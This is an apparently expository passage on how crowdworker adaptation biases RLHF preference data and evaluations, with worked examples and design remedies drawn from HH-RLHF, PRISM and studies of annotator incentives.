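At the end of a round, a team usually asks whether the new policy beats the old one. The win rate is another average over contexts:

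W = Σ_c d_eval(c) · P(new preferred to old in context c)

If experienced workers hold the test conversations, their habits determine how much each kind of conversation counts in the evaluation, and they judge the responses by their own tastes. Those habits and tastes have already shaped the training data. In HH-RLHF, the overlap went further, because Bai and colleagues added the conversations in which workers compared models to the training data.

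In another invented example, a new policy wins 80% of comparisons on requests with word limits and 50% on everything else. Experienced workers set a word limit in 40% of their requests, and ordinary users in 5%.

| People asking | Calculation | Win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers | 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 50% | 62% | 85 |
| Ordinary users | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 50% | 51.5% | 10 |

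Both win rates are correct for the people concerned. The mistake would be to report the first as an estimate of the second.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose Ruth has spent a week learning the current policy's faults and then compares it with a policy from a month ago. If she remembers the current faults better than the old ones, her questions will expose them more often, and the current policy will look worse than it would to a newcomer. If both policies share a fault, questions about it produce two bad replies and push the win rate toward 50%.

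Held-out comparisons have a similar weakness. If a team sets aside a random 5% of its data, Ruth's word limits will be in both the training set and the test set. The preference model's accuracy then shows how well it predicts comparisons like those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues similarly trust their own scores to predict people's choices only if the crowdworkers represent those people well.

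In one evaluation, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose whole conversations, including the user turns and high-quality replies from an imaginary assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the online model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The crowdworkers' own questions could not have influenced this result, although their tastes still could have. Bai and colleagues warn that the result may not represent performance on real-world tasks.

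Tests with fixed answers also remove the influence of the workers' tastes. On a set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written earlier, the preference model was 86% accurate, while people averaged 75%. Large RLHF models also improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. These results make it unlikely that training had only taught the models to please the same few dozen workers. But the models in both tests were trained on the base and rejection-sampling tranches, which predate the weekly rounds in which workers had the most opportunity to adapt to a changing assistant.

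## Designing rounds that limit or use worker adaptation

Whether a company should discourage workers from learning the assistant's faults depends on what it wants the data for. A worker who has learned to expose a fault by setting word limits is useful if the company wants to find faults, but she distorts the data if it wants to train and test the assistant on what ordinary users ask.

Many companies want data on both ordinary use and the assistant's weaknesses. The safest way to get both is to run two streams and record which one each conversation belongs to. Suppose a company instead tells all workers to use the assistant normally but look out for weaknesses, and a third of the opening turns end up as tests. The data then overstates how often users set word limits, while the other two thirds of the openings do nothing to find faults. The company can't sort the openings afterwards, because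 "Describe a thunderstorm in exactly 31 words" could be a test or an ordinary request.

Labels of this kind change what people ask. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had participants choose one of three conversation types before writing anything: unguided, about their values, or about something controversial. The type was significantly related to every one of the 22 topics the researchers identified in the opening turns except climate change. It also affected which models people preferred. The small open model zephyr-7b ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. These were ordinary user turns from a single session, so the study shows that instructions can change what people ask, but not that they keep the mix of prompts stable over weeks.

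In HH-RLHF's separate streams, workers chose the better reply when seeking help and the more harmful one when red-teaming, so the data contained few examples of a good answer late in a hostile conversation. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers choose the better reply in both streams. In an early trial, however, some workers were confused by having to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one, and they made errors, so the instructions need to separate the two jobs clearly.

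### A stable panel or steady rotation

A stable panel suits red-teaming, because workers get better at finding faults with practice and the company trains them only once. In ordinary preference collection, however, a stable panel gradually becomes less like the public. Real users also gain experience, so the panel should have a mix of experience close to theirs rather than consist only of novices, and that mix should stay the same from round to round.

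Fixed terms limit workers' experience better than replacing people at random. If a company replaces a random fifth of its workers each round, the average worker will eventually have completed four rounds, and a third of the workforce will have completed five or more. If everyone leaves after five rounds, with a fifth of the workforce replaced each round, the average is two and nobody has completed more than four. Workers still adapt, but the amount of adaptation in the data stays about the same from round to round, so it distorts comparisons between rounds less.

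Rotating workers costs money and somewhat lowers data quality. Bai and colleagues tried recruiting from MTurk's general and international workforce and found the data considerably worse in spot checks, although they did not study this systematically. New workers also need time to learn the guidelines.

OpenAI chose labelers for its 2022 work on following instructions partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this as a case in which annotators extend the designers' judgement. A panel chosen this way is useful to a company that wants its standards applied consistently, but it is poor evidence of what the public wants.

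For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. After a survey, they asked each person to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which wrote two replies per turn.

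| | Anthropic's select group | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 30 | 1,396 who held conversations |
| Conversations per person | Roughly 300 for an MTurk worker in the online phase (estimate) | 5.7 on average |
| Time on the project | About five weeks in the online phase, plus earlier tranches | About 70 minutes |
| Guidance | Daily contact on Slack | A choice of three conversation types |

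PRISM's participants had almost no time to adapt to the models, but also little time to explore them. The researchers told the models to keep replies within 50 words, partly to reduce fatigue, and this limit rules out most work on long documents. Conversations had to last at least two turns, and many ended after two. One in ten participants was not familiar with language models at all. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of topic, combined with the variety of models and participants, makes controlled experiments harder and limits statistical power.

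Breadth still matters for representing the public. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, the model rankings were so noisy that support was spread fairly evenly across the top ten. Rankings from a panel of 30 would be even noisier. It makes sense to use a small, skilled panel to find faults and a broad, changing group for ordinary requests.

### Caps on each worker

A cap limits how much one person's habits can affect the data, including any template she uses. The right cap depends on what a new worker costs. Let F be the cost of recruiting and training one worker, c the cost of a conversation, and r the similarity between a worker's own turns, as in the design effect described earlier. To estimate what people ask as precisely as possible for a given budget, the best number of conversations per worker is

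m* = √(F(1 − r) / (c · r))

With hypothetical costs of $60 to recruit each worker and $2 per conversation, and r = 0.05, the best number is about 24 conversations per worker. If recruitment costs four times as much, the best number doubles to 48. At $2 per conversation, 300 conversations per worker would be best only if recruiting each worker cost about $9,500.

The formula covers only opening turns and leaves out any benefit from practice, so it applies to the ordinary stream and not to fault-finding. A cap also hinders research on adapting models to individuals. For that reason, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists many conversations per annotator as a strength of its dataset.

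### Pay and checks on care

Paying workers per task produces conversations quickly but rewards making easy requests and reusing templates. Hourly pay removes that incentive but gives workers no direct reason to concentrate. A company could add a bonus for careful work if it had a reliable way to measure care.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose measuring it by giving workers some of their own comparisons again. In their model, a worker judges carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. The chance that she makes the same choice twice is

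P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds. If δ is 0.1, a worker who is careful 95% of the time repeats her choice in about 93% of cases, and one who is careful 80% of the time does so in 86%.

Checking against an expert distinguishes these two workers much less well, because careful people disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer a given reply, and the expert has the same 70% chance of preferring it. The more careful worker then agrees with the expert 57.6% of the time and the less careful one 56.4%. Liu and colleagues calculated that for three of four existing preference datasets, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 comparisons per worker.

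The advantage of repeats depends on careful people being consistent with themselves. If a careful person would choose a given reply only 70% of the time, she would repeat her choice just 58% of the time, and repeats would be no better than the expert. People did change their own labels on the hidden repeats in the study of research papers described earlier.

Liu and colleagues also compare a fixed bonus for passing a consistency threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured consistency. Both leave the company short of the ideal case, in which it could observe workers' care directly. With n checked comparisons, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts it by a little over half with the bonus and by three quarters with proportional pay. The threshold works less well because a worker who expects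 to pass comfortably can take less care and still expect to pass.

These results come from theory, existing datasets and simulations; no real workers were paid under either scheme. They also concern labels rather than open-ended conversations, where a worker could become more consistent by asking easier questions. The repeated items should therefore come from a common set chosen by the company. The company should also reverse the order of the replies the second time, because otherwise someone who always picks the left-hand reply would be perfectly consistent.

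Another kind of check uses comparisons with clear answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, selected realistic comparisons on which a preference model was most certain. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these "golden questions" separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". The researchers suggest using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because workers can learn to exploit a small set.

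Comparisons in which one response is clearly better can reveal carelessness, but they are likely to miss a gradual change in a worker's standards, which should appear first in close comparisons. A company watching for label drift therefore needs both kinds. It should also hesitate before deleting the work of anyone who fails these checks. In the preference data Ghafouri and colleagues studied, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. A company that tightened its filter between rounds could mistake the filter's effect for a change in workers' preferences.

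### Topics, plans and suggestions

Assigned topics keep the mix of requests steady and stop workers from abandoning subjects such as cinema showtimes. But a worker with no interest in mortgages may write a lifeless question about them, and assigned topics miss any needs the company hasn't thought of.

Ganguli and colleagues met both problems in red-teaming. They left the choice of topic fairly open to encourage creativity, and the workers never tried to get the assistant to write malicious code. Anthropic's researchers also found successful role-play attacks that were missing from the data. Yet when reviewers sorted a sample of attacks using a list of 20 tags, they often needed "Other", so a list of assigned topics would have left gaps as well. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining assigned topics with free choice. In the ordinary stream, a company could assign topics in half of the conversations,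 drawing them at random in proportion to how often its users ask about them, and let workers choose in the rest.

The red-team project also asked workers to write a short plan before each conversation. Ganguli and colleagues wanted workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. A plan makes a template slightly slower to reuse, and it records what the worker intended before she saw any reply. Writing one would take perhaps 30 seconds, or about 8% of a six-minute conversation. Some workers used templates anyway. The researchers did not compare conversations with and without plans, or test plans as a remedy for adaptation, so we don't know whether they helped.

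On an ordinary task, workers' plans could help distinguish "I need a birthday message" from "I want to see if it can count". But the instructions would have to ask what workers need, because asking for a strategy might encourage them to adopt one.

Suggestions from researchers, such as Anthropic's Slack message, can fill gaps quickly but make adaptation harder to recognise. This drawback is minor in the fault-finding stream. In the ordinary stream, managers should explain how the interface works and how to judge replies, but avoid suggesting what to ask. If they must make suggestions, they should record the date of each one and send it to a random half of the workers first.

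### Session length

Evidence for a particular limit on session length is weak. Reddit users wrote shorter comments as a sitting went on, but most people labeling pictures stayed accurate. Short sessions should help keep the quality of opening turns from falling, while long ones give workers time to draft and revise a document. Limiting the number of new conversations in a sitting, instead of the minutes worked, would mean workers need fewer fresh ideas, without cutting a good conversation short. Ganguli and colleagues grouped red-team conversations into sets of five, but this didn't limit the number per sitting because workers could start another set right away.

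### Several versions of the assistant at once

In the final phase of HH-RLHF, Anthropic often deployed several snapshots of the assistant at once. Bai and colleagues say only that this "perhaps" made the data more diverse, and they did not test whether it limited adaptation.

Mixing old and new snapshots of the assistant in each round might limit adaptation somewhat, because the quirks of any one version become less useful to know, but workers can still learn the faults that the versions share. Including old snapshots also means training the preference model on some replies that the newest policy may no longer produce.

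Several versions may also write similar replies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 21 models each wrote sets of four separate replies to everyday questions. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Policies also learned people's differing values better when trained on varied replies from one model than on ordinary replies from all 21.

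That evidence concerns replies and labels, but deliberately varying the replies may also affect user turns, because a worker who regularly sees two clearly different replies has less reason to look for requests that make them differ. Nobody appears to have tested this. The drawback is that some of the varied replies may be ones the policy would never produce by itself.

Pairing a stronger version with a weaker one can also show whether people are paying attention. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, developed this check for members of the public who occasionally choose between two replies while using a chatbot. Such users know what they wanted from their own requests, but a company can't vet them or ask them to repeat a choice. Cai and Li assume that

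P(chooses the stronger version's reply) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is the person's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger version. If μ is 0.7, an attentive person chooses the stronger version 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%.

Worker adaptation can distort the result of this check. Suppose Ruth's rate falls from 70% to 60%. With μ fixed at 0.7, the formula gives her an attentiveness of 0.5. But she may be as attentive as before and have moved on to requests where the two versions are closer, so μ is now 0.6. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes the same μ for everyone, although they suggest grouping users when that is unrealistic. The company should estimate μ separately for each kind of request.

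### Correcting the mix afterwards

If the ordinary stream has drifted, the company can give under-represented requests more weight. The weight for each type of request is its expected share in use divided by its share in the data. This example uses invented figures:

| Type of request | Share collected | Share expected in use | Weight | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 70% |
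| Advice | 30% | 30% | 1 | 55% |
| Factual questions | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 45% |

Without weights, the new model wins 60.5% of comparisons. With them, it wins 53%. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a fifth of the data now counts for half of the result. The share of the effective sample that remains is

1 / (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 1² + 0.2 × 2.5²) = 1 / 1.63, or about 61%

so 10,000 openings are worth about 6,100, before any further loss from workers repeating themselves.

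Weights can't restore requests that nobody wrote, and they magnify the quirks of rare ones. If 2% of users ask about cinema showtimes but only two of 10,000 openings in the data do, each of those two gets a weight of 100, and one worker's odd phrasing or careless choice counts 100 times. Weights also leave the requests within each type unchanged. If experienced workers ask only obscure factual questions, giving those questions more weight makes the data more obscure. The company has to collect the missing requests, preferably from newcomers.

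### What to record and when to act

Each comparison needs a few extra fields, which are cheap to store at the time and often impossible to reconstruct later:

- a pseudonymous code for the worker that stays the same in every round, with the key to real names kept elsewhere
- the worker's task number, counted from her first day on the project
- the date and time
- the model version behind each reply, including the rejected one
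- the version of the instructions, with any assigned topic or suggestion
- the stream, ordinary or fault-finding

In every round, the company should also give workers some repeated comparisons (anchor items) and recruit a small sample of newcomers from the same source. It should decide in advance what results would make it act. If it tracks 20 types of request and reacts to any difference that would arise by chance 5% of the time, it can expect one false alarm per round. It can avoid many of these by waiting for the same result in two successive rounds. The threshold for acting also has to suit the sample. With 30 newcomers holding five conversations each, the measured share of a request that makes up 20% of openings has a standard error of at least 3 points, so a company that set its threshold below about 7 points would often react to chance differences.

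| Check | Result that should trigger a change | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items with clear answers | A worker does much worse than in her own earlier rounds | Talk to her and shorten her sessions before removing any data |
| Anchor items that are close | Returning workers' choices shift the same way in two successive rounds | Review the guidelines and stop treating old and new labels as interchangeable |
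| Experienced workers' openings against newcomers' | The gap for a common request exceeds the limit in two successive rounds | Move experienced workers to fault-finding and bring in new people |
| Newcomers' openings against earlier newcomers' | The share of a common request changes by more than the limit | Look for changes in instructions, interface or recruitment |
| Each worker's share of openings | One person supplies more than 5% | Lower the cap |
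| Effective sample after weighting | Less than half remains, or an expected request is missing | Collect the missing requests |
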